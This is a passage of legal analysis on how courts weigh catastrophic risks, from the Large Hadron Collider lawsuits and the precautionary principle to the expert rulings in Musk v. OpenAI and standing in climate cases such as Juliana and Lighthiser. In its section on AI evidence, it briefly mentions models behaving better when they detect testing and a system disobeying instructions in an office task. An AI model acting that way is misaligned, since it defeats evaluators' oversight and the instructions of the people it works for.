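*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) examines this problem through a real dispute. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had built the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around in which beams of particles collide at close to the speed of light. A few critics feared that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Two physicists concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Johnson tried to convert that phrase into a probability. If the destruction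 of the Earth counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the phrase means zero and infinite when it means one in a trillion. Both readings are fair, but a court weighing expected losses would refuse an injunction under the first and grant one under the second.

Putting a finite price on extinction avoids the infinity, but the result then depends on the price. Posner had tried this in a book about catastrophes, using an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island. Some people feared that it could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. Posner valued a life at $50,000, a figure he derived from how little people pay to avoid tiny risks, and multiplied it by six billion people. He doubled the total to allow for future generations, which made $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting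 for time. At a risk of one in 10 million a year for ten years, the expected loss was $500 million. The collider's benefits were worth $2.1 billion and its costs were $1.7 billion, so after subtracting the expected loss, the project had a net value of minus $100 million.

Johnson changed the guesses slightly, raising the annual benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life to $35,000, and found that the same collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations. Including it would reduce the gain to about $950 million, which does not affect his point.) He then tried a more usual value of $5 million a life, which put the cost of extinction at $30 quadrillion. Counting every year of life until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable raised it to about $3.9 septillion, a number with 25 digits. With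 that figure, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has an expected cost of almost $4 trillion, far more than any collider is worth. At the other extreme, American tort law generally awards nothing for death itself, only for the suffering before it and the losses of surviving relatives, so the damages might be zero if everyone died instantly.

The formula is therefore useful when the stakes have a market price or something close to one. Extinction has no such price, so a judge who assigns it one has in effect already decided which side wins.

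### The lawsuits against the collider

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in several places, but no judge ever ruled on whether it was safe. According to Johnson, the first attempts failed early. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because a treaty gives CERN immunity from lawsuits there, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing, without giving reasons, an urgent request to halt the machine.

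In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, representing themselves, sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the collider. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), they argued that the government should have studied the environmental effects first, as a federal statute requires for major federal actions. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case because American involvement was too small for the statute to apply. Even if they had won, the statute would only have required a pause in American participation while officials wrote a report. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because it thought the feared injury was too speculative.

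In Germany, a claimant named Schröter asked the courts to make the government use its membership of CERN to prevent the machine from running at full power. The lower courts refused, and she complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which had decided *Kalkar*. In February 2010 that court declined to take up the complaint. It held that she had not coherently explained how the experiments could destroy the Earth, that general distrust of established physics was no substitute for an explanation, and that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving one.

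The collider has since run for years. Johnson had pointed out in advance that this would not strictly prove the critics wrong, because in their scenarios a tiny black hole could sit inside the Earth for a long time before anyone noticed.

### Judging the people who assess the risk

A judge cannot check the physics, and almost everyone who can has a stake in the answer. Johnson concluded that judges should examine how reliable the risk assessors are, a task much closer to their ordinary work. He proposed four subjects for them to look into:

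1. Theory: whether the science behind the safety assurance is new or changing quickly. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who defended the collider, called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject".
2. Workmanship: whether the particular study could contain a wrong calculation, bad data or a mistaken assumption.
3. Group psychology: whether the organisation discourages doubt. Investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that pierced the shuttle's heat shield.
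4. Self-interest: whether the assessors' careers or funding depend on the project going ahead.

The chance that a risk assessment is wrong can matter more than the figure it gives. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, whose work Johnson cites, set out the arithmetic. Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one in 1,000 such calculations has a fundamental flaw, and the true risk would be one in 10,000 if this one were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, which makes the overall risk about 100 times the scientists' figure. Evidence of how often such calculations fail can therefore help a judge estimate the danger.

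In his 2016 article, Johnson applied the idea to government agencies that approve their own experiments. Before the Long Island collider started up in 2000, its safety report used one model to cap the risk of destroying the Earth at one in 10,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". (The cap was later revised to one in 100,000.) When regulating private companies, American agencies often treat a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person as a reason to act. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of more than 700,000 deaths. The real risk may have been far below this upper limit, but Johnson objects that nobody outside the agency was responsible for deciding whether it was acceptable. Government immunity and gaps in the statutes keep most such decisions out of court, and he argues that judges should review them without deferring to the agency.

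A weakness of his proposal is that evidence about the assessors is not evidence of danger, since scientists can be self-interested and still be correct. CERN's best argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and much denser stars at higher energies for billions of years, and those stars still exist. Detailed versions of this argument need difficult theory, but its strength depends little on anyone's funding. Large laboratories also tend to have proud scientists and worried managers, so a judge who looks for group psychology and self-interest will nearly always find some. Johnson thought his preliminary review looked unpromising for CERN, but he took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. The method seems most useful for deciding how much to trust an official assurance after the claimant has shown, by other evidence, how the harm could happen.

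### Fanciful claims

If courts accept a tiny probability when the alleged harm is huge, a claimant can win by alleging a worse harm. Someone who cannot show that a new phone mast causes headaches could instead allege that it might end civilisation. Johnson accepts that frivolous objectors could exploit the courts if judges stopped every project whose science was too complicated for them to follow.

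A workable answer, from the German ruling on the collider, is for a court to refuse to consider the size of a harm until the claimant has described a mechanism consistent with known facts. The asbestos claim in *Reserve Mining* would have passed this test, since doctors already knew that inhaled asbestos caused cancer, but the phone mast claim would fail it. Judges can also demand more support for more extravagant allegations, because it is easier to make up a harm to billions of people than to find evidence for one.

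This does not deal with dangers that are credible but very improbable. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A court that ignored every risk below one in a million would be accepting a chance of killing everyone that regulators may consider too high for killing one person. But if it set no minimum, it would have to consider stopping a great many useful activities. *Kalkar* leaves judges to decide case by case which risks are too small to count. This is unsatisfying, but it may be the best they can do while nobody can measure such small probabilities with any confidence.

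### Catastrophe on both sides

Stopping a dangerous activity can be dangerous too. At Wilsonville, the EPA warned that heavy machinery could rupture the buried drums and cause fires, explosions or clouds of gas, the same kinds of disaster that the villagers feared if the drums stayed. The physicist Stephen Hawking called the Large Hadron Collider vital if the human race was not to "stultify and eventually die out". If a defendant can argue that a court order would also risk extinction, both sides of the formula are infinite and the comparison is meaningless.

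The better approach is to give the same catastrophe the same value on both sides, so that it cancels out. Suppose a laboratory wants to study a deadly virus. There is a one-in-10,000 chance that the virus escapes before trial and causes a pandemic, and a one-in-50,000 chance that pausing the work until then leaves the world without a vaccine for an equally bad natural outbreak. If the claimants have a 40% chance of winning at trial, the judge compares 0.4 × 1/10,000 with 0.6 × 1/50,000. The first figure is more than three times the second, so the judge should grant the injunction. If the pause were as dangerous as the research, the judge should deny it.

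A court should count on the defendant's side only the extra danger that the order itself would cause. A year without a collider was very unlikely to doom humanity, whatever the collider's long-term value, so Hawking's point was a weak objection to a preliminary injunction, though it would have been a stronger one against a permanent ban. In the virus case, both probabilities are guesses, and a modest error in either could reverse the answer. A judge might avoid the choice by allowing the research to continue in a more secure building, which would reduce the risk of an escape without giving up the vaccine.

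## Proof when the science is unsettled

A judge can weigh one risk against another only after somebody has proved what the risks are. In civil cases the claimant normally bears that burden. The standard is the balance of probabilities (in the United States, a preponderance of the evidence), so the claimant must show that a fact is more likely true than not. If the evidence on each side is equally strong, the claimant loses.

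That standard suits past events. If a judge thinks it 51% likely that a drum leaked last year, the judge treats the leak as having happened. A leak ten years from now is not yet a fact, so the judge has to take two steps. The first is to decide whether the claimant has proved the present facts that create the danger, such as the thickness of the steel and the direction of the groundwater. The second is to estimate the chance of future harm from those facts and decide whether it is high enough for the legal rule that applies, such as "likely" in *Winter* or "strong probability" in *Vastint*. A claimant can therefore prove a small risk to the ordinary standard by showing that a 5% chance of disaster more likely than not exists, but whether 5% is enough depends on the legal rule.

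Scientific disagreement usually hurts the claimant. Suppose the Doyles' expert says the rock under Norfield's waste store is fractured, Norfield's expert says it is solid, and both are equally convincing. The judge must treat the rock as solid, however bad the pollution would be.

### The precautionary principle as a legal test

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and many treaties and statutes now contain it. The Australian judge Brian Preston turned it into a detailed legal test in *Telstra v Hornsby* (2006). His paper *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (2017) explains the test and answers its critics.

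The phone company Telstra wanted to build a mobile phone base station in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney. Some residents feared that its radiation would harm their health, and the local council refused permission, according to a summary by UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency. Telstra appealed. Preston held that the principle applies only if two conditions are both met:

1. A threat of serious or irreversible damage: the damage need not have begun. The court considers how far it would spread, how long it would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether public concern has a rational basis.
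2. Scientific uncertainty: there must be considerable doubt about the nature and extent of the threat. The graver the possible damage, the less certain the threat has to be.

The uncertainty must also be scientific. Preston adopted a test of "reasonable scientific plausibility" from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. A purely theoretical risk can pass if it comes from a rigorous hypothesis that some scientists support, even if only a minority, but speculation and intuition are not enough.

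Australian courts disagree about how probable a "threat" must be. A South Australian court took the word to mean a likelihood, while the Supreme Court of Victoria accepted any risk that was not far-fetched or fanciful, even an extremely unlikely one.

If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the company behind the project, which must show that the threat does not exist or is negligible. If it cannot, the decision-maker must assume that the damage will happen. The project may still go ahead, because the assumed damage is only one factor and social or economic benefits may outweigh it. Precautions must also be proportionate to the threat, taking their cost into account, and Preston rejected the goal of zero risk. A company might therefore satisfy the principle by changing its project instead of giving it up.

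Telstra won its appeal. The base station's emissions met the safety standard by a wide margin, so Preston found no threat of serious damage and the burden of proof did not shift.

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel objected that requiring scientific plausibility could exclude the unexpected dangers that had inspired the principle. Preston replied that without this requirement, people could block any project by alleging a serious danger, and that nobody could design a precaution, short of a total ban, against a danger that science cannot describe. His answer is convincing for courts, which need evidence they can test, though legislatures are freer to act without it.

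The principle mostly governs public decisions. In *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others* (2006), for example, the New South Wales Land and Environment Court applied it to the environmental assessment of a proposed coal mine's greenhouse gases. India's Supreme Court treats it as part of the country's environmental law even where no statute mentions it. But it does not shift the burden of proof in an ordinary English or American nuisance claim, so the Doyles could not rely on it against Norfield.

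Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle is now part of general international law and, together with the right to life, obliges governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is and that lawyers still debate the principle's exact meaning. Even if they are right, the duty would fall on governments and not directly on AI companies.

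### When a risk is only hypothetical

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court considered how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. Farmers had long given healthy animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that related medicines would stop working. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*).

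The court held that authorities needed a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and enough evidence to conclude that a risk existed. They did not need conclusive proof that the risk was real or serious, but they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific support. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), risk implies some probability of harm.

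The court upheld the ban. The Council could depart from its committee's advice because it had its own scientific reasons, including several studies that suggested a link between the additives and resistance in humans. The court also noted that resistance is virtually irreversible once it develops. But as in *Ethyl*, the leaded petrol case, the judges were reviewing a public authority's decision, so they looked only for an obvious error and did not decide which scientists were right.

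### A fishing limit despite disputed science

The *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999) are a closer precedent for an injunction, because the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea itself restrained the activity. Japan had started an experimental fishing programme that took tuna beyond its agreed quota. It said it needed the experiment to find out how well the stock could recover, and that the extra catch was harmless. Australia and New Zealand argued that the catch could endanger the stock, and each side cited scientific evidence.

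The tribunal admitted that it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but ordered urgent measures. All three countries had to keep to their last agreed quotas, which were 6,065 tonnes a year for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. Any experimental catch counted towards a country's quota unless the others agreed otherwise. The judges approved the limits by 18 votes to 4. They called for "prudence and caution" but did not mention the precautionary principle in their own reasoning, although Australia and New Zealand had asked them to order compliance with it.

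Several facts made the decision easier. Everyone agreed that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level ever, the treaty expressly allowed temporary orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and Japan had previously accepted the quota. The order lasted less than a year, because an arbitration panel revoked it in August 2000 after deciding it had no power to hear the dispute. Still, the case shows that judges can restrain a risky activity without first settling the science. It also helps answer a frontier developer who argues that only building more powerful models will show whether they are dangerous, since Japan made much the same argument about its fishing.

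### How American judges screen experts

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert may testify. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the testimony to rest on enough data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the facts. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assess reliability by considering factors such as whether the method is testable, how often it produces errors, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it.

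Some judges applied these requirements too loosely. A 2023 amendment therefore states that whoever calls the expert must show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets them (Ta, Burns and Azih, 2025, *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation*). In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling for Monsanto, made without a trial, against claimants who blamed a cancer on its weedkiller Roundup. The court stressed that judges should not presume that expert evidence is admissible (Reed Smith, *Ninth Circuit Gets on Board with the Rule 702 Amendments*).

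"More likely than not" here refers to the reliability of the testimony, not the probability of the harm, so a geologist with a well-tested method may testify that a landslide has a one-in-1,000 chance. Reliability is harder to show for an expert on an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody can test the method against earlier catastrophes or measure its error rate.

### The extinction evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

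Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose in order to make money. He wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony.

Local News Matters, a news site in the San Francisco area, reported on the hearing in March 2026. OpenAI's lawyer objected especially to an estimate in Russell's evidence that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything) carried a 1% to 3% risk of existential catastrophe each year for ten years. That adds up to about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer said the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about their own families.

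Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Russell's testimony in *Pretrial Order No. 2* on 25 March 2026. She allowed him to testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it poses substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks. But she excluded his opinion that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody dealt with them adequately.

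She gave two reasons. First, Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. An expert may not simply pass on hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Second, she held that so far as Russell's opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed the opinion's value as evidence.

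Musk's lawyer raised the issue again on 30 April, after the trial had begun. The judge again refused to let Russell discuss extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She said this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", although a federal court might hold one some day. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* reports that Russell still told the jury about cybersecurity threats and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). He even described the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI as a threat to humanity, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Musk lost the case in May and said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

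The ruling decides little about a lawsuit to stop dangerous AI development. Extinction was a side issue in Musk's dispute about a charity, so evidence about it could distract the jury without helping much, but that evidence would be central in a case about the danger itself. Judges usually decide whether to grant an injunction without a jury, so unfair prejudice is less of a concern, and many American judges accept hearsay when they rule on a preliminary injunction. Gonzalez Rogers's order does not bind other judges. She also found Russell qualified to testify about AI's risks.

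Her objection to borrowed probabilities would still matter at a full trial. A claimant would need an expert who had worked out an estimate and could defend it under cross-examination, or one who could explain, from test results and known mechanisms, how the harm might happen without giving numbers. The second kind of testimony would be easier to get admitted, but it might not persuade a judge that the harm is likely, as *Winter* requires.

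### Evidence about climate change and evidence about AI

Climate claimants can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Governments approve the main summaries of its reports line by line, so a government that disputes them in court has to disown text that it accepted. Partly for this reason, judges in climate cases have often treated the basic science as settled. Someone suing over AI would have much weaker evidence:

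| What the judge needs to know | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What experts agree on | IPCC summaries that governments have approved | The International AI Safety Report, whose expert authors decide what it contains |
| Whether the danger is growing | Long records of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels | Tests of models and reports of incidents, mostly from recent years |
| How much conduct is too much | Carbon budgets | Nothing comparable |
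| How likely the worst outcomes are | Physical models that scientists can check against past warming | Surveys and personal forecasts |

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit and have a given chance of limiting warming to a given level. In 2021 the IPCC put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A judge can compare a country's plans with a share of that figure. Nobody has calculated what limit on computing power or model capability would keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below a given level.

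The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to an IPCC report. It would help a claimant show that scientists take a danger seriously and that a developer should have known about it. But the defendant would quote it too, because it records experts' disagreements.

Surveys of experts have a similar weakness. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. That might satisfy Preston's plausibility test, since the support of a minority of scientists is enough. It would not show that a catastrophe is likely, because the researchers agreed only that AI could cause one. Druzin and colleagues add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, but their footnote for this also cites a separate survey. A defendant's lawyer would use this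 confusion about the figure's source to attack the evidence.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, are more useful because they concern the defendant's own product. If testers with no training in biology made much more progress towards a weapon with a model's help than without it, the judge would have evidence of how the model could contribute to harm and a measure of how much it helped. The defendant could reply that the test does not show how many people would misuse the model. Evaluations can also understate the risk, since a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

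The burden of proof matters a lot when tests are inconclusive, like those that led several developers to add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. If the claimant has to prove danger, an inconclusive test is weak evidence. If the developer has to prove that the danger is negligible, as under *Telstra*, it could lose the case on the same test.

Documented incidents show what AI systems do outside a laboratory. They resemble the earlier trespasses that help landowners get injunctions. But the claimant would need an expert to explain why a system that disobeyed instructions in an office task might one day cause mass deaths. News reports of incidents are also hearsay. Gonzalez Rogers excluded testimony as hearsay because it quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article. The claimant would need witnesses or internal records, and the developer holds most of the records. American courts can order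 a defendant to hand over relevant documents, but usually only after the claimant has defeated a motion to dismiss the case.

### When a developer's own words count against it

A developer's public statements are easier to obtain. In American federal courts, a party's statement is not hearsay when the other side uses it against that party. Lawyers call such a statement an admission, even if the speaker was not conceding anything. A company's admissions include statements by people authorised to speak for it, and statements employees make about matters within their jobs while they still work there. An admission can be an opinion, and the speaker does not need first-hand knowledge. English civil courts generally admit hearsay, so lawyers there argue mainly about how much weight it deserves.

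An admission counts only against the party responsible for it. Druzin and colleagues list Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, among those who have expressed worry about existential risk from AI. A claimant could use Altman's statements as admissions against OpenAI but not against Google. Statements by former employees can also be hard to use. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about his reasons for leaving, because they were hearsay and Musk had no other relevant use for them. But she allowed testimony about an article by two former board members, who had answered questions about it under oath.

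A forecast can be an admission, because the rule on admissions covers opinions. How much it proves depends on what the speaker was in a position to know. A company's report that its model gave testers working instructions for a weapon is strong evidence, because the company saw the results. If its chief executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, that is good evidence that the company foresaw the danger, which matters in negligence, but poor evidence that the chance is 10%. The company can also contest the remark's weight, perhaps by saying it was meant to win support for regulation, whereas a formal admission in its court papers would normally settle the point.

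Musk, for example, told the jury he had worried that AI "could also kill everyone", and gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Someone suing xAI, his AI company, could try to use what he said against it. The testimony would help show that Musk knew about the danger, but he gave no probability and was describing his views from roughly a decade earlier.

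## Who may sue over a risk that everyone shares

Strong evidence of a danger doesn't help someone who isn't entitled to sue. A claimant normally needs a personal stake, and a danger that threatens everyone may give nobody a stake different from anyone else's. The Doyles can sue over their own well. But if a company were about to do something with a 2% chance of killing everybody in the country, a judge might tell each person who complained that this was a matter for elected politicians.

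American federal courts are strict about who may sue. Article III of the US Constitution lets them decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court infers from those words that federal courts may not hear someone whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law or governing badly. Lawyers call this a generalised grievance. The rule stops judges from supervising the whole government at the request of anyone who dislikes a policy.

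A rule against suing over widely shared harms would protect the people who do the most harm if courts took it too far. In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the Supreme Court warned that if injured people could not sue because many others were injured too, nobody could challenge the most harmful government actions. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it said that a widely shared harm can still count if it is concrete, and gave the example of a mass tort, a legal wrong that injures many people. Death is a concrete harm, so a shared danger of death should pass this test. Claimants more often fail because the danger is too uncertain, because they cannot trace it to the defendant, or because a court order would not reduce it.

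### Injury, causation and redressability

A claimant in a federal court has to show three things. Judge Dana Christensen listed them in a 2025 climate ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Lighthiser v. Trump*:

1. Injury: the claimant has suffered, or will imminently suffer, a concrete and personal harm. Damage to the environment does not count unless it also harms the claimant.
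2. Causation: the harm is "fairly traceable" to what the defendant did, and does not result from the independent choices of someone outside the case.
3. Redressability: a ruling for the claimant would probably reduce the harm.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two members of a conservation group said that American-funded projects in Egypt and Sri Lanka threatened endangered animals they hoped to see on future trips. Neither had made travel plans. The Supreme Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not establish an imminent injury.

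The Court has since used two wordings for how likely a future injury must be. The stricter one comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a statute that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, because they expected the surveillance to pick up their own calls with clients and sources. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The claimants' fear depended on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this statute rather than another power, that a special court would approve, that the interception would work, and that it would catch the claimants' own conversations. Some had already spent money on precautions, such as flying abroad to talk in person. The majority held that people cannot create standing by spending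 money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

But the *Clapper* majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court used "or" to join that wording to the stricter "certainly impending". An anti-abortion group wanted to criticise politicians' voting records and feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The Court unanimously let the case proceed. Any harm that is certain to come is also a substantial risk, so a claimant should only have to show a substantial risk. Defendants still quote *Clapper*, however, and the Court did not specify in either decision how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

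Whether the harm depends on other people's choices seems to matter most. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which the *Clapper* footnote cites, farmers feared that genes from an engineered alfalfa would spread into their ordinary crop. The Court accepted that this was a substantial risk, and that the farmers were already injured because they would have to test their seed and take steps against contamination. Pollen spreads without anyone deciding to spread it, whereas the surveillance in *Clapper* depended on decisions by officials and judges. Someone who fears that a dangerous AI model will escape its developer's control could cite the alfalfa case, but someone who fears that a stranger will misuse the model has a problem more like the one in *Clapper*.

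Whether someone may sue over a risk also depends on the remedy they seek. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. It had sent reports about 1,853 of them to businesses and kept the other warnings in its files. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the people whose reports were not sent could not claim damages merely because the agency might have sent them. But it said that a person facing a future harm may seek an injunction to prevent it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". This distinction helps people who fear a catastrophe, since they want to prevent it and have little use for compensation.

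### A state and the rising sea

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the most useful Supreme Court decision for someone who fears gradual, widely shared harm. In 1999 a group of 19 private organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and Massachusetts and other states joined the organisations in challenging the refusal in court. The sea had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres during the 20th century and was already taking land owned by Massachusetts. The Court held by five votes to four that Massachusetts could sue.

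Justice John Paul Stevens gave two reasons for treating Massachusetts more leniently than an ordinary claimant. First, Congress had created a right to challenge the agency's refusal, and someone using a procedural right like that need not meet the usual standards for redressability and immediacy. Second, Massachusetts was a sovereign state that, on joining the United States, had given up powers an independent country could use against pollution, such as negotiating a treaty with China or India. The Court therefore owed it "special solicitude".

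Stevens then found that the state had shown each element of standing. Losing coastal land injured the state as its owner, even though climate change affects everyone. American vehicles produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, which he considered a meaningful contribution. Regulation could slow global warming without stopping it, and a partial remedy was enough. He also wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real".

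Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by three other justices. He found no basis in earlier cases for giving states special treatment. He wrote that a harm to humanity at large was hard to reconcile with the requirement of a personal injury, and that predictions about the coast in 2100 made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless". He also argued that new American cars accounted for only a small fraction of world emissions, and that growth in countries such as China and India could outweigh any reduction. His argument about other countries is serious whenever a claimant sues one contributor among many, but if it always succeeded, every contributor could avoid being sued by pointing to the rest.

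The Court only required the EPA to reconsider its refusal and base its reasons on the statute. It did not order anyone to cut emissions. Special solicitude has also weakened since then. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not challenge federal immigration policy, and Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked in a separate opinion that the majority had not mentioned the doctrine.

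### Juliana, from 2015 to 2025

Private citizens sought much more in *Juliana v. United States*. In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon. They argued that it had promoted fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger, and so had violated their constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". According to the Environmental Law Institute, they asked for a declaration and an order requiring the government to prepare and carry out a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove excess carbon dioxide from the air. Judge Anne Aiken let the case proceed in 2016, planning to decide whether the government was liable before considering remedies.

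In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case before trial by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the claimants had concrete injuries. It also found enough evidence for a trial on causation, since the United States had produced over a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012. The claim failed on redressability, which the majority said required the claimants to show that the order would probably help and that a court had the power to make it.

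The majority doubted that the relief the claimants sought would help them. A declaration might comfort them but would not reduce global warming, and their own experts had said that even ending federal support for fossil fuels would not prevent catastrophic climate change. The majority was more certain that the court lacked the power to grant the relief. Any effective plan would involve many policy decisions that belonged to Congress and the president, and a judge would have to supervise the results for decades.

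Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She thought an order that merely postponed disaster would have real value, so the court could do something for the claimants. "And 'something' is all that standing requires," she wrote. Her argument that an order would help was stronger than the majority's argument against it, because *Massachusetts* had accepted a remedy that would only slow the harm. Her reasoning does less to address the majority's worry about courts managing national energy policy.

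The claimants then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Juliana v. United States*. The ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends with Supreme Court's cert* reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled in May 2024 that they still lacked standing. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 March 2025, ending it after almost ten years without a ruling on whether the government had violated anyone's rights.

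### Lighthiser v. Trump

Two months later, 22 young people, several of whom had taken part in *Juliana*, brought a narrower case. They challenged three 2025 executive orders in which President Trump told federal agencies to promote oil, gas and coal. They asked Judge Christensen to declare the orders unlawful and forbid agencies to carry them out, rather than asking for a plan.

Christensen heard live witnesses over two days in September 2025, and the government called none. One expert for the claimants estimated that the executive orders would add 205 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035. The government answered that the 2027 figure was under 1% of the world's energy emissions. In *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), the Ninth Circuit had denied standing to claimants who blamed five oil refineries, partly because the refineries' effect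 on the global climate was too small to detect. Christensen found that the orders would make a meaningful difference, and that at least some of the claimants had shown injury and causation. For instance, one had asthma and feared worse wildfire smoke, and three lived near trains carrying coal from a mine that had been allowed to operate for 16 more years.

Christensen also considered *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge rules that favoured electric cars. The justices said that even one extra dollar of revenue would satisfy redressability. Christensen reasoned that if one dollar was enough, avoiding 205 million tonnes of pollution a year should be too. But he reluctantly dismissed the case because he thought *Juliana* left him no power to grant the injunction. He would have had to examine every climate-related decision since January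 2025 to see whether an agency had made it because of the three orders.

On appeal, in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the dismissal on 2 June. They did not decide whether the claimants were injured, but they rejected Christensen's view of causation. They reasoned that the harm would come from many future agency decisions, and that the claimants could only speculate that the executive orders, rather than other lawful powers, would cause those decisions. Blocking the orders might therefore not prevent similar decisions. The judges also agreed that the injunction would put one trial court in charge of national energy policy, and held that a declaration alone would not reduce the harm. They relied on an April 2026 ruling against children who had challenged how the EPA values future harms. Those children had failed to show injury, causation or redressability,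 according to Bloomberg Law's *Youth Lose Appeal Over EPA's Emissions 'Discounting' Rule* (2026).

On 10 August the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Lighthiser*, and none of its judges asked for the full court to take the case (Clark 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*). The claimants' lawyers at Public Justice (2026) objected that the panel had ignored evidence nobody had contradicted. The panel's decision is unpublished, so it does not generally bind later courts, but *Juliana* still binds courts within the Ninth Circuit.

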